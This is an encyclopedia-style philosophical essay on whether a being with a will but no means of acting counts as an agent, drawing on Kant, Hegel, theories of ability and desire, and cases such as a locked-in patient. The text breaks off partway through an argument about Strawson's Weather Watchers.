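# Agency in itself and agency for others: whether a being with a will but no means of action is an agent

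## The question, and the terms "in itself" and "for others"

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. People are agents, and on most views so are many animals. Stones and rivers are not, although they cause changes. An agent usually has wants, makes decisions and has some grasp of its situation, and it also has outer means of acting, such as hands or a voice. Philosophers disagree about whether a being with these inner states but no means of acting is an agent.

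One way to handle the disagreement is to distinguish two kinds of agency. *Agency in itself* is the agency a being has through its own will or decisions, whether or not anything outside it changes or anyone can tell. *Agency for others* is agency that shows in the shared world, either because it changes that world or because other people can recognise it. "Will" here means the power to settle on ends and set oneself to bring them about. A being with a will and no means of action would then have agency in itself but not agency for others. Whether this answers the question or only names the difficulty depends on what the two terms mean, and neither is as clear as it looks.

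One case is a *prisoner* in a locked cell who wants to get out and has decided to leave at the first chance. His body works, but the door stops him.

A *patient who can still move an eye* has had a stroke. She can look up and down and blink, but she can't move anything else at will. Doctors call this locked-in syndrome. If someone reads out the alphabet, she can spell out words.

A *motionless patient* can no longer move any muscle at will, and nobody at the bedside can tell whether she is conscious. Suppose she is fully conscious, follows the conversation around her and makes decisions.

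Finally, imagine a *being without effectors*. An effector is any part or device through which a being changes its surroundings, such as a limb, an eyelid or an output channel. This being has never had one, but it has wants and thoughts and makes decisions. Some philosophers would say this is impossible, because nothing could want or think without ever having been able to act. Assuming for now that such a being is possible makes it easier to see what else the definition of an agent requires.

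The obstacle is a door for the prisoner and a nerve pathway inside the body for the two patients. The being without effectors faces no obstacle, because it never had any means of action to obstruct.

### What "capacity to act" covers

The usual account of agency goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and an essay Donald Davidson published in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, both explained action in terms of *intentional* action. Suppose a woman intentionally turns on a light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. She alerted him unintentionally, but it is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". An event that is intentional under no description is not an action. On their early view, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which requires a goal and some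 belief about how to reach it. A being is therefore an agent if and only if it has the capacity to act intentionally.

The answer depends on what "capacity" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) entry illustrates the ambiguity with two tennis players. One is at the service line with a racquet and ball, and nothing prevents her from serving. She has the *specific* ability to serve. The other has had the same training but is miles from any court and has no racquet. There is still a good sense in which she can serve, and philosophers call this her *general* ability. Someone who asks whether a being has the capacity to act may be asking about either kind of ability.

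The prisoner has the general ability to walk to the next village but lacks the specific ability, and nobody infers that he has stopped being an agent. He also keeps many specific abilities, such as the ability to pace, shout or refuse food. David Hume, in his *Enquiry* of 1748, defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will", and denied it only to the prisoner in chains. He did not suggest that the chains also take away the prisoner's will.

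The patient who can still move an eye is also an agent on either reading. Philosophers of action call the things a person can do without first doing something else *basic* actions. Raising a hand is a basic action, while giving a signal by raising it is not. This patient has only two or three basic bodily actions left, but as long as someone is watching, she can use them to do many other things, such as answer a question, dictate a letter or turn down a treatment.

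The two readings may classify the motionless patient differently. She has no specific ability to move anything, so if agency required one, she would not be an agent. But a dreamless sleeper also lacks that ability, and people do not stop being agents every night. The definition should therefore mean general ability, though it is less clear whether the patient has a general ability to move.

Some philosophers want to say that a retired ski instructor whose body can no longer manage the slopes is still, in a sense, able to ski. They argue that ability requires only success in some relevant circumstances, which need not be the actual ones. In that sense the motionless patient can still speak, because she would speak if surgeons could repair the pathway from her brain to her muscles. The literature on dispositions offers a similar example: a crystal glass stuffed with packing material would not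 break if someone struck it, yet it is as fragile as ever. Perhaps paralysis likewise prevents the patient from using an ability she still has.

Kadri Vihvelin (2013) distinguishes *narrow* abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, from *wide* abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Exact duplicates therefore share their narrow abilities wherever they are. If a duplicate of a prisoner were placed in an open field, he could walk away. A duplicate of a motionless patient would still lie there, so the patient seems to have lost a narrow ability that the prisoner has kept.

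This depends on what belongs to her internal constitution. If the damaged pathway is part of her, she has lost the narrow ability to move. If it is part of her surroundings, because it does none of the wanting or deciding, she keeps that ability but is prevented from using it, like a prisoner. Ordinary speech favours the first option, since people usually speak of weak legs as part of themselves, not their surroundings. But ordinary speech developed around bodies that mostly work, so it is unclear how much it should count here. Vihvelin also allows that someone may lack a narrow ability at a particular time and keep the general ability, provided that she has the narrow ability at most other times. This covers an hour under anaesthetic, but it is hard to extend to fifteen years of paralysis.

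Even these grounds for crediting an ability are missing for the being without effectors, which has no training and has never had a means of action. Romy Jaster (2020) proposes, in a simplified version of her view, that someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The difficulty is deciding which situations are relevant. To credit the being with an ability to act on the world, we would have to include situations in which somebody gives it an arm or a voice and the time to learn to use it. But including such situations would also give a newborn baby the ability to play the violin. Without them, the being has no ability to act outwardly, in either the general or the specific sense.

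An ability can also fail because a person cannot choose to use it, and this is easy to confuse with the other failures. Keith Lehrer (1968) imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. His hand works normally, and he would have taken a sweet if he had chosen to, but he cannot choose to. The motionless patient has the opposite problem: she can decide to speak, but nothing follows. Both lack an ability in the everyday sense, but only her case bears on whether a will without means is enough for agency, because his problem lies in the will itself.

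So far "act" has meant "act on the world", but the definition does not require this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on abilities defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. The power to speak French qualifies, but the power to understand it does not, because understanding a sentence is not typically something one does. The power to will is an ability only if willing is itself an action, which is contentious. If willing is an action, the motionless patient and the being without effectors now have a specific ability to act, so both meet the definition regardless of what they might do in other circumstances.

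Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer not to set a single threshold for being an agent. They use "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. They describe agents by how far they possess each of seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected value to available behaviours, decision-making, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards the light scores low on these scales, but they still think it has some claim to be called an agent.

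The motionless patient's profile is much higher than the larva's, but very uneven. She represents her situation in detail, has goals and can form plans. Chai and Railton define decision-making as the capacity to select *and initiate* behaviour, and she can only select it. She can learn from events she did not expect, but not from the results of her own movements. Their minimal form of agency, found in a motion-sensitive light switch, is a disposition to respond to stimuli in one of a few fixed ways. If only outward responses count, the patient may lack even this, though she has nearly all the capacities above it on the scale. A profile describes her better than a yes or no would, but it leaves open whether lacking the minimal form disqualifies her as an agent.

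### Where "in itself" comes from

The phrase "in itself" comes from Kant, or at least he made it famous. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), he contrasts a thing in itself with the thing as it appears to us, as we meet it in space and time and connect it with other things by natural laws. He uses the contrast to make room for freedom. Kannisto, in *Freedom as a Kind of Causality*, summarises the idea by saying that freedom, a capacity to start causal chains without prior grounds, belongs to things in themselves, while the causality of nature belongs only to appearances. The same action can therefore be free when considered as it is in itself and caused by earlier events when considered as an appearance.

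Kant applies this to agents in the book at A538–541/B566–569 (the standard page numbers of the two editions). He argues that every cause must have a *character*, meaning a law by which it produces its effects. An acting person has an *empirical* character, through which her actions fit into the order of nature and follow from other appearances. We may also ascribe to her an *intelligible* character, through which she causes those same actions without herself being subject to the conditions of time or of natural law. We cannot perceive an intelligible character and can only think of it, using the empirical character as our guide. As Kannisto explains, theoretical reason can show only that such freedom is logically possible, and assurance that it is real has to come from our practical side, as beings who act.

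For two reasons, the cases do not map directly onto this distinction, and it would be wrong to say that the motionless patient has an intelligible character but lacks an empirical one.

Kant's empirical and intelligible characters belong to a single acting subject and concern the same actions. The intelligible character is the cause of actions that do appear, not a set of actions that never happened.

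The other, more fundamental reason is that, for Kant, being hidden from other people does not make something "in itself". He holds that we know even our own minds only as they appear to us, through what he calls inner sense. If the prisoner makes up his mind on Tuesday night and tells nobody, his resolution is private, but it still comes after some thoughts and before others. It is therefore an appearance, like any other event in time. The same is true of everything the motionless patient silently decides. As far as anyone can experience it, the agency in itself that these people have is what Kant calls appearance.

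Kant's distinction carries over loosely, as the difference between being the source of one's decisions and how this looks to an observer. When Kant discusses a will that gets nothing done, as in his remarks on the good will and on mere wishing, he relies on different distinctions.

The term "for others" has later origins. "Being for another" is a category in Hegel's *Science of Logic* (1812–1816), where Hegel pairs it with "being in itself" and applies both to anything definite. He thinks neither can exist without the other. What a thing is in itself has to show in how it relates to other things, and a thing in itself without any relations is, for him, an empty abstraction. His account of freedom has a similar structure. Roy (2006) takes the title phrase of *In seinem Anderen bei sich selbst zu sein*, "being at home with oneself in one's other", as Hegel's definition of freedom. A Hegelian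 would therefore be suspicious of an agency that is complete in itself and merely happens to lack outward expression. This objection to the split needs an argument, since the vocabulary alone does not establish it.

"Being for others" is Sartre's term, from *Being and Nothingness* (1943). In his example, a man kneels at a keyhole, absorbed in what he sees, then hears footsteps in the corridor and is suddenly ashamed. He has become an object in somebody else's world, and existing this way under another's gaze is his being for others. But Sartre reserves "in itself" for the being of mere things, such as stones and inkwells, and calls consciousness "for itself", so "agency in itself" is close to a contradiction in his vocabulary.

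The label "agency in itself and agency for others" combines a Kantian term with a later one, and it is safest to read both in the plain senses given at the start.

Among recent writers, Dai (2024) comes closest to the same contrast in *Beyond Personhood*, which separates *mechanistic* from *volitional* agency. Mechanistic agency is mainly the ability to take action in the world given some information, while volitional agency is actively making decisions in accordance with internal desires. In Dai's view, AI systems may well be mechanistic agents but are not volitional ones. A being with a will but no means of action is the reverse, since by stipulation it decides in accordance with its desires but cannot act in the world.

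Dai uses a definition by Christian List and Philip Pettit as a model of the mechanistic view. On this definition, an agent has states that represent its environment, states that specify how the environment should be, and the capacity to process the two so that it intervenes suitably when they don't match. The motionless patient has both kinds of state. Whether she has the capacity to intervene is again the question about general and specific ability.

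### Two readings of "for others"

"For others" here does not mean "on behalf of others". It could be misread that way because in law and economics an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, as an attorney acts for a client. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) discuss that sense alongside the philosophical ones in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

"Agency for others" can mean two things. On the *effect* reading, it is agency that affects the shared world. Writers on AI tend to understand agency this way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe systems that pursue goals independently, "thereby exerting causal influence on the world", and they quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors.

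However, almost anything can have causal influence. The sociologist Bruno Latour treated anything that makes a difference as an actor, including a hammer and a door closer. Krause, in *Agency*, resists this for the standard reason that Hurricane Katrina caused a great deal of misery in New Orleans, but nobody holds the hurricane accountable. She calls something an agent only if it is a source of activity that can respond to ideas of what ought to be. On the effect reading, then, an effect counts as agency for others only if it comes from a will.

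On the *recognition* reading, agency for others is agency that other people can recognise or are prepared to ascribe. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a radical version of this idea in a 1949 essay on the ascription of responsibility and rights. He argued that when people say "he did it", they are holding someone responsible, much as a judge does in giving a verdict, more than they are reporting a bodily movement with a mental event behind it. The claim stands unless some excuse defeats it. Peter Geach objected in 1960 that the words seem to mean the same inside conditionals ("if he did it, he will be sorry"), where nobody is holding anyone responsible. Hart later gave up the theory.

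Daniel Dennett's version has lasted better. His *intentional stance* is the practice of predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on agency explains, Dennett holds that ascribing mental states, and agency along with them, is appropriate when it successfully predicts behaviour. Most defenders of the usual account are realists instead, who think the ascription is appropriate only if the right internal states are there. The prisoner and the patient who can still move an eye count as agents on both views, but the views differ over the motionless patient. She produces no voluntary behaviour for the intentional stance to predict, at least while her paralysis lasts. A realist holds that there is still a fact about whether she has the right internal states, though the people in the room cannot see it.

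In *Agents without Agency*, a recent paper on AI, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to defend a more thoroughly social view. They argue that agency is a status that arises in social interaction, not a property of an individual, and that it may vary with the observer. They cite research in which some users saw the same kind of chatbot as an agent and others did not, and they borrow the phrase "social licensing" for the process by which people come to treat something as an agent they can hold to account. Their purpose is partly practical, since a company that persuades the public that its product is an agent may shift blame onto the product.

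This seems a sensible way to study what people do. Unlike the individual view, it explains why counting something as an agent can matter so much to those who might otherwise take the blame. But it gives a strange result as an account of what agency is. Suppose one nurse thinks the motionless patient is unconscious and another is sure she is awake. If agency is simply what observers ascribe, the patient is an agent for the second nurse but not for the first, and neither nurse is wrong. Yet one of them is wrong. If the first nurse later learns that the patient was awake, she will think the patient had been an agent all along, not that she became one that afternoon.

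People also ascribe agency where there is none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that viewers of a short film of moving geometrical shapes readily described the shapes as having wants and intentions. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly warns that anthropomorphic language can mislead us about systems that merely display human-like characteristics. One advantage of keeping the two terms separate is that ascription can decide whether something is an agent *for others* without also deciding whether it has a will.

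An action can have an effect without anyone recognising it as an action. If the prisoner scrapes mortar from the wall at night and hides the dust, he intentionally changes the shared world without anyone knowing. The patient who can still move an eye is worse off if her doctors take her blinks for reflexes. Suppose she blinks to ask for the light to go off, and a nurse dims the lamp because her eye looks irritated. She gets the effect she wanted, but nobody recognises her blink as an action.

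The reverse is possible too. The motionless patient's brother is rightly convinced that she is awake. He tells her about two houses he might buy and asks which she prefers, and she makes up her mind. He recognises her as someone who decides, yet her decision changes nothing in the room. His beliefs about her affect how he behaves, but he would have behaved the same way had she preferred the other house.

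This second kind of separation has a limit. The brother can know that his sister decides things without being affected by any particular decision of hers. But to know which house she prefers, rather than guess from her past tastes, he needs something that depends on her preference, such as the movement of an eyelid or the readings of a brain scanner. Once he has that, her decision has an effect outside her, so she has agency for others on the effect reading too. The same limit applies to the being without effectors. Someone who knew how it was built might have good grounds for thinking that it decides, but attaching an instrument that displayed its decisions would give it an effector.

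## Kant on willing without the power to act

Near the start of his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant claims that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage, wealth and health are worth having, but each can make a bad person more dangerous. To show that a good will owes none of its worth to results, Kant imagines one that entirely lacks the resources to carry out its aim, either through some misfortune or because a "stepmotherly nature" has given it too little (4:394, the volume and page of the standard German edition). It makes its greatest effort and achieves nothing. Kant thinks it would still shine like a jewel, with its full worth in itself. Usefulness would only be the setting that makes the jewel easier to handle.

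Kant adds in brackets that the will left over must be "the summoning up of all the means insofar as they are in our control", not a mere wish.

As Wood explains in *The Good Will*, Kant holds that failure takes nothing away from the goodness of a good will, but he doesn't say whether a good will with terrible results is better overall than a bad will with good ones. The passage is about the worth of willing well, which is different from the dignity that Kant ascribes to all rational beings. Kant takes for granted that a will that gets nothing done is still a will. This assumption is what matters for the being with a will but no means of action, since Kant seems to be describing exactly such a being.

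The condition in brackets makes this less certain. Kant describes a will that wholly lacks the resources for its aim and yet summons all the means in its control. The easiest reading is that the will has some means, but not enough. Kant's description is a good fit for a man who tries to swim to a drowning child but can't overcome the current. Whether it also fits someone who can't get into the water at all depends on what Kant thinks wanting and willing are.

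### The faculty of desire, choice and wish

In the *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), Kant defines the *faculty of desire* as the power to become, through one's representations, the cause of the objects of those representations (6:211). A representation is anything in the mind that is about something, such as a perception, a thought or an image. Fix and Pendlebury, in *The Rational Faculty of Desire*, connect the definition with a letter of 1772 in which Kant contrasts two ways for a representation to match its object. When a woman sees a cup of tea, the tea causes her representation of it, but when she makes a cup because she would like one, her representation causes the tea.

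Kant also defines *life* here, as a being's capacity to act in conformity with its representations. Taken literally, this would mean that a being with no means of action isn't alive. But he probably didn't mean only outward action, since in the *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786) he names thinking, together with the feeling and willing that depend on it, as the only inner activity we know of.

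Kant divides the desire that rational beings have in accordance with concepts into two kinds (6:213). It is *choice* (*Willkür*) if the person is conscious that she can bring about its object by acting, and *wish* (*Wunsch*) if she is not. For example, someone chooses to open the window but wishes that the rain would stop. The *will* (*Wille*), strictly speaking, is the same faculty of desire considered in relation to what determines choice, which lies in the person's reason.

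The labels "choice" and "wish" apply to particular desires, so the same woman can choose one thing and wish for another at the same moment. If she loses her means of action, many of her choices become wishes, but that doesn't take away her faculty of desire. Kant says that the will in a broad sense includes mere wish as well as choice, insofar as reason can determine the faculty of desire. So a being that could only wish would still have something he is prepared to count under the will.

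Elsewhere Kant ties the will more closely to producing effects. In the *Groundwork* he calls it a kind of causality that living beings have insofar as they are rational (4:446). He also holds that to think of a being as having a will is to think of it as conscious of its causality in regard to actions (4:449).

Kant's account of means and ends is even more demanding. He argues that anyone who wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his control, at least insofar as reason governs what he does (4:417). He considers this true by definition, because to will something as *my* effect is already to think of myself as a cause that acts and uses means. In his example, dividing a line into two equal parts by a reliable method requires drawing two arcs from its endpoints. Someone who knows this and completely wills the division also wills to draw the arcs. A being that knows of nothing it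 could do to divide the line can want it to be divided, but can't think of the division as an effect possible through itself, and so on this account can't will it.

### When there are no means to summon

Kant meant to separate a good will from a mere wish by requiring that a person summon all the means in her control, but this condition doesn't separate them when she has no means. She meets the condition if she leaves none of her means unused. If she has ten and uses nine, she fails, but if she has none, she meets it without doing anything. An idle daydreamer with no means therefore meets it too, and so does someone with no means who wouldn't have acted even if she could.

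On a strict reading, a being without means has nothing to summon, so it can only wish, and the jewel passage doesn't cover it. On a more generous reading, the summoning could consist in the person's effort, or in her readiness to use whatever means she might get. Kant's mention of "greatest effort" favours the generous reading, although effort normally has to go into some activity.

The prisoner is the easiest case, because he has means. He can test the door, watch the guards and save bread, and whether he does these things shows whether he wills his escape or only wishes for it. He can only wish to walk out tonight, since he knows the door is locked. His decision to leave at the first chance falls between willing and wishing. He is conscious that he can walk through an open door, but he doesn't control whether anyone opens it. Fix and Pendlebury think Kant's account allows for such a decision.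 When action is impossible, they argue, the will can be ready to act if the occasion arises. They cite the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where Kant says that the will can determine itself to produce an object "whether the physical power is sufficient or not" (5:15).

Suppose the patient who can still move an eye wants to end a quarrel with a friend. She spends an afternoon blinking out a letter, which is then lost in the post. This is almost exactly the situation Kant describes. She uses nearly all of the few means she has and achieves nothing, but she has clearly done more than wish.

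The motionless patient has no outward means, but Kant doesn't require the means in our control to be outward. Suppose she wants to stop resenting the doctor who misread her first scan. She can turn her attention to other things and, when the anger comes back, remind herself how little information he had. These are means to an inner end, and as far as she knows they may work, so she can choose that end. Suppose she also wants to comfort her brother, who is crying beside the bed. She knows that nothing she can do would help, so by Kant's definition she can only wish to comfort him.

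It still seems wrong to treat this wish as a daydream. If the pathway to her muscles recovered, she would speak at once, and she knows what she would say. She has the readiness that Fix and Pendlebury describe, and a lifetime of talking gives it content.

The being without effectors can have inner ends too, such as setting itself a problem and working at it. But it is hard to say that the being is even ready to pursue outward ends, because there is nothing definite for it to be ready to do. Barbara Herman, in *The Will and its Objects*, distinguishes merely lacking a capacity from having an *incapacity*. A bird that can't sing has an incapacity if it is trying to mate, because nobody can describe what is going wrong without mentioning song. People merely lack the capacity to leap over tall buildings. Herman uses the distinction to explain Kant's view of wrongdoing, but it fits these cases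 as well. The motionless patient's silence is like the bird's, while the being without effectors is more like a person who can't leap over a tall building. A Kantian can say that paralysis frustrates the patient's will to act outwardly, but the being has no such will.

### Inner acts and honest mistakes

A Kantian might reply that this puts too much weight on outward action, because settling on an end or a principle is itself something a person does. Kant calls the principle on which someone acts a *maxim*, such as "when I meet someone in need, I will help". He often writes as if adopting a maxim were an act. In the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he speaks of freedom in both the inner and the outer exercise of the will (6:214), and he says that ethics, unlike law, makes internal actions into duties (6:219). Wood quotes a related claim from *Religion within the Boundaries of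 Mere Reason* (1793), that no incentive can determine the will to action unless the person has taken it up into a maxim (6:24). Sympathy, for example, leads someone to help only if she makes helping her principle.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant adds that everyone can always satisfy the command of morality, because it concerns only the maxim and not the physical ability to produce what one wants (5:36–37). He also claims that practical concepts bring about what they refer to, the disposition of the will (5:66). If so, inner acts fit the definition of the faculty of desire surprisingly well. The motionless patient represents herself as having forgiven the doctor, and partly because of that representation she comes to forgive him, so her representation has caused its object within her own mind.

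Herman, by contrast, takes the passage on choice and wish to mean that people choose their actions but not their ends, at least not directly. Someone whose end is to climb a mountain can choose to buy boots for it, but she didn't acquire that end by the same kind of choice. If Herman is right, a being without means of action can't exercise choice by adopting an end. But later in the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant calls having an end an act of freedom, arguing that nobody can have an end without making something his end (6:385). This counts against a strict version of Herman's reading, although her qualification "at least not directly" leaves some room for Kant's claim.

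Fix and Pendlebury raise a different worry, that Kant's moral law commands people to *act* only on certain maxims, and having them isn't enough. If it were, a healthy person could do her duty by sitting still with excellent principles. They accept that someone who can't act through no fault of her own is blameless, and perhaps admirable if she looks for a chance to act. But they say this is because she can't act, and they deny that morality required only the right thought. In their terms, a will that is ready to act is in a certain state but hasn't yet performed its act.

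This seems right for outward duties such as helping a neighbour, but it has less force for inner ones. If the patient resolves every morning to stop brooding and broods until evening, she has failed, and if she does stop, she has succeeded in thought. A being without outward means can therefore pursue some inner ends, and fail to achieve them, though this doesn't turn its wishes about the outside world into choices.

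A being without means might also be able to choose because Kant's definition of choice mentions the *consciousness* of an ability, not the ability itself. Suppose a patient paralysed by a stroke wakes the next morning, doesn't yet know what has happened, and decides to call a nurse. If a confident belief in her ability is enough, she chooses to call. A week later she has the same desire and still has no means of acting on it, but now she knows this, so she only wishes to call. On this reading, she loses her choice by learning the truth about her condition. Agency would then depend, oddly, on error, since a being without effectors could choose to act on the world for as long as it was mistaken about itself.

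Perhaps people can only be conscious of abilities they really have. In that case the patient merely wished that morning, and mistook her wish for a choice. Kant doesn't settle the matter. In his theory of property he requires that people have the physical power to use an object of their choice (6:250), which suggests the stricter reading. But he also remarks that we usually learn what our powers are only by trying them. If so, people must often set themselves to do things before they know whether they can. The remark is in a footnote answering a critic who had noticed that wishes don't seem to fit his definition of desire.

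### Rehberg's objection and Kant's two footnotes

The critic was August Wilhelm Rehberg, who in 1788 reviewed the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where Kant had already used the same definition of the faculty of desire. Rehberg pointed out that we desire many things we know we cannot cause. People wish that yesterday had gone differently, or that the dead were alive. These are clearly desires, so the definition seems wrong. *Dutifully Wishing* (Englert 2017) reconstructs how Kant dealt with the objection over the next five years.

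Kant drafted his first answer in about 1789, in a long footnote to an introduction to the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* that he left unpublished (20:230–231n). He admitted that in wishing, the faculty of desire is "in contradiction with itself", but he thought this a matter for empirical psychology. His definition describes the faculty before something else deflects it, just as logicians can state the rules of good reasoning without discussing the prejudices that lead people to reason badly. Kant also gave a moral warning against wishing. Novels and mystical tales encourage empty desires, he wrote, and these overexcite the heart and wear it out for nothing. He ended more mildly, suggesting that nature has its reasons for letting people strain after things before they know their own powers.

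The footnote wasn't in the book when it came out in 1790. By October 1792, Kant had added a reworked version to the manuscript of the second edition. He told his publisher, Lagarde, that it was the only important correction, and gave this as a reason not to advertise the book as improved. The new footnote appeared in 1793 (5:177–178n).

In this version, Kant drops the moral warning and says that everyone would admit that they can't produce the object of a wish by the wish *alone*. But he claims that every wish still contains a representation of itself as a cause of its object, even when the person knows that it isn't adequate to produce that object. He thinks this is easiest to see in longing. He also thinks that even prayers for rescue from a disaster that people see no way of avoiding show that representations are related to their objects as causes. On this account, Rehberg's examples fit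 the definition, because someone who wishes is exercising the power to cause the object of a representation, even though the exercise isn't enough to produce it.

Notes from Kant's metaphysics lectures, which Fix and Pendlebury quote, describe an empty desire as an effort, or "dead power", in which the person is conscious both of a causality and of its inadequacy. The phrase recalls Leibniz's physics, in which a dead force is one that has not yet produced any motion. One of his examples is a stone held in a sling. Unlike a stone lying on the ground, it pulls on the cord, though it doesn't fly off.

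Englert believes that Kant changed his mind about wishing because of his views on the *highest good*. By 1793, Kant held that the human race as a whole has a duty to promote this good, which he describes in the *Religion* as a community united under laws of virtue without coercion. No individual can bring this about, and nobody knows whether humanity can, so Kant needed a kind of desire that has some effect even though its object is beyond the individual's power.

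Englert points to what the *Religion* calls the spirit of prayer, a standing wish to be a worthy member of the kingdom of God. Kant says that people can and ought to have this wish "without ceasing" (6:194–195). If the wish is earnest, it brings about its own object, because it improves the character of the person who has it. Englert contrasts such moral wishes with idle ones, such as wanting to wake up tomorrow as a beetle, or the longing of a painter who has already submitted his picture and can do nothing more to win the prize.

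The texts support part of this reading. In 1789 Kant treated wishes as a deviation that his definition did not need to cover, and in 1793 he argued that it does cover them, so he evidently thought the point important. It is less clear that he had previously denied that wishes have any effect. In the unpublished footnote, as Fix and Pendlebury quote it, he already says that representations repeatedly strain our powers to make their objects actual. Englert himself cites lecture notes from 1784–85 in which idle desires "move us to try our power".

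Kant still criticizes wishing in the 1793 footnote, where he calls such desires fantastic and says that they put a person in contradiction with himself. He also mentions prayer there alongside superstitious means of getting what is naturally impossible, so the mention is only weak evidence that he had come to see wishing as a duty. The *Religion* provides better evidence, but its example raises a problem. If the wish to become a better person can bring about its own object, then that object is within the person's power, and by the 1797 definition the wish looks more like a choice. Englert answers that a moral wish also aims at a community that the person can't produce by herself. So there is good evidence that Kant came to see every wish as an insufficient cause, but weaker evidence that he came to see wishing as valuable in itself.

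Even on the weaker conclusion, the motionless patient who longs to comfort her brother exercises the same faculty as someone who gets up and comforts him. Kant wouldn't have to say that her paralysis has replaced her will with something of a different kind.

But it is hard to say what the patient's wish causes. Englert reports that Thomas Höwing asked in 2013 why a wish should have a causal relation to its object if it can't help to bring that object about. Englert replies by appealing to the shared duty. One person's moral wish can't create a better world, but it prepares that person to act, and many people acting together might succeed. The patient can't contribute in this way while she is paralysed, and the being without effectors never can. Their wishes can exhaust them or improve their characters, but these effects aren't what the patient wished for, which was for her brother to feel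 better.

### Hegel on the deed

Hegel would object to looking for a person's will behind his actions. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) he discusses physiognomy, the practice of reading character from faces, whose practitioners claimed to know what someone was really like whatever he did. Hegel quotes the satirist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, who imagined a man being told that he acts honestly but that his face shows him to be a rogue at heart. Lichtenberg recommended answering with a box on the ear. Hegel agrees, and concludes that the true being of a person is his deed. Others can speculate endlessly about a man's intentions and talents, but a deed is something definite, such as a theft or an act of courage.

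Hegel repeats the idea in section 124 of the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), where he writes that the subject is the series of his actions, and that if the actions are worthless, so is the will behind them. In a remark from his lectures, which an editor later added to the section, he discusses a Latin saying that in great things it is enough to have willed. Hegel accepts that people should will great things, but insists that they must also be able to achieve them. He says the laurels of mere willing are dry leaves that were never green, in sharp contrast with Kant's comparison of the good will to a jewel.

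On this view, the motionless patient is the person her past actions made her, though she has not acted since her stroke. The being with no means of action has never acted, so it seems to be nothing in particular.

A Kantian can reply that Hegel is mostly attacking people who are able to act. The physiognomist ignores what a man has done. The would-be hero has had his chances, and "I meant well" is his excuse for not taking them. Later in the *Phenomenology*, Hegel criticises the "beautiful soul", who won't act for fear of spoiling her inner purity. Kant has no reason to defend any of these people, because they leave means unused and so fail his condition. The motionless patient has no means of acting, so an appeal to good intentions is not an excuse in that case.

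Hegel's account of deeds also depends on the will. In section 117 of the *Philosophy of Right*, he holds that people are responsible only for those aspects of what they bring about that they knew and intended, so intention is part of what distinguishes a deed from an accident. A Kantian will ask why the will, if it matters that much in ordinary action, should count for nothing when a nerve fails and the body doesn't move.

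Suppose two motionless patients have the same history and the same grievance against the same doctor. One spends a year learning to forgive him, while the other plans her revenge in detail. Neither does anything an observer could record. Then both recover, and one writes the doctor a kind letter while the other sets out to ruin him. It would be strange to say that they became different only when they began to act, but that would follow if a person were simply the series of her outward deeds.

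A Hegelian might answer that this example still relies on deeds, because it describes the difference between the two women by what they go on to do. He might add that until then neither woman can be sure what she has become, since it is easier to forgive a man one never has to meet. Kant would accept this uncertainty and deny only that a difference has to be verifiable to exist. In the *Groundwork* he says that no example can prove that someone acted purely from duty, because a secret fear of disgrace or of some other danger might always have played a part (4:419).

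The Hegelian also points out that people often find out what they intend by trying to do it, and this is harder to answer. Someone who sets out to be generous has to discover what other people need and how much she is willing to give up, and her intention becomes more definite as she does. Both patients learned such things before they were paralysed. The being without effectors never had the chance, so its intentions towards other people would stay vague. Its inner aims could still become more definite, since it can find that a proof doesn't work, or that it has stopped concentrating an hour after resolving to concentrate.

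## Desire without any disposition to act

Kant counted wishes as desires, so on his view people can desire things they know they can't bring about. Many recent philosophers connect desire more closely with action. According to the *dispositional theory*, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* entry illustrates what it calls the most widely held theory of desire with the example of Nora, who wants tea. On this theory, her desire consists in being disposed to do what she believes will get her some. She may also feel good about tea and keep thinking about it, but these are only side effects. If she wrongly believes the tea is in the left-hand cupboard, she will look there, and finding the cupboard empty doesn't show that she wanted something else.

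Pettit (1998) points out in *Desire* that this kind of account defines desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action, and not by any particular feeling. This is one of its attractions, since a woman can want for three years to finish her thesis and feel nothing about it on most days. The theory also fits Anscombe's remark in *Intention* that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The remark alone doesn't commit her to the theory, because a sign of wanting isn't the same thing as wanting. But she set mere wishing and hoping aside, and thought that the kind of wanting she was interested in doesn't exist in a man who does nothing towards getting what he wants.

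If the dispositional theory is right, the being without effectors may be impossible. It has wants by stipulation, but it seems to have no disposition to act on the world, so it couldn't want anything in the world to be different. The motionless patient's desires would also be in doubt, unless paralysis only stops her from acting on dispositions she still has.

### The Weather Watchers

Strawson gives a well-known counterexample to the theory in *Mental Reality* (1994). In a passage quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), he imagines the *Weather Watchers*, a race of intelligent creatures who live rooted to the ground and care deeply about the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in an objective world in space. But they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior", because they lack the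 physiology for it. Their mental lives have no observable effects, and the Weather Watchers aren't even disposed to behave in any way.

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If wanting something just is being disposed to act so as to bring it about, nothing can want something without having such a disposition.
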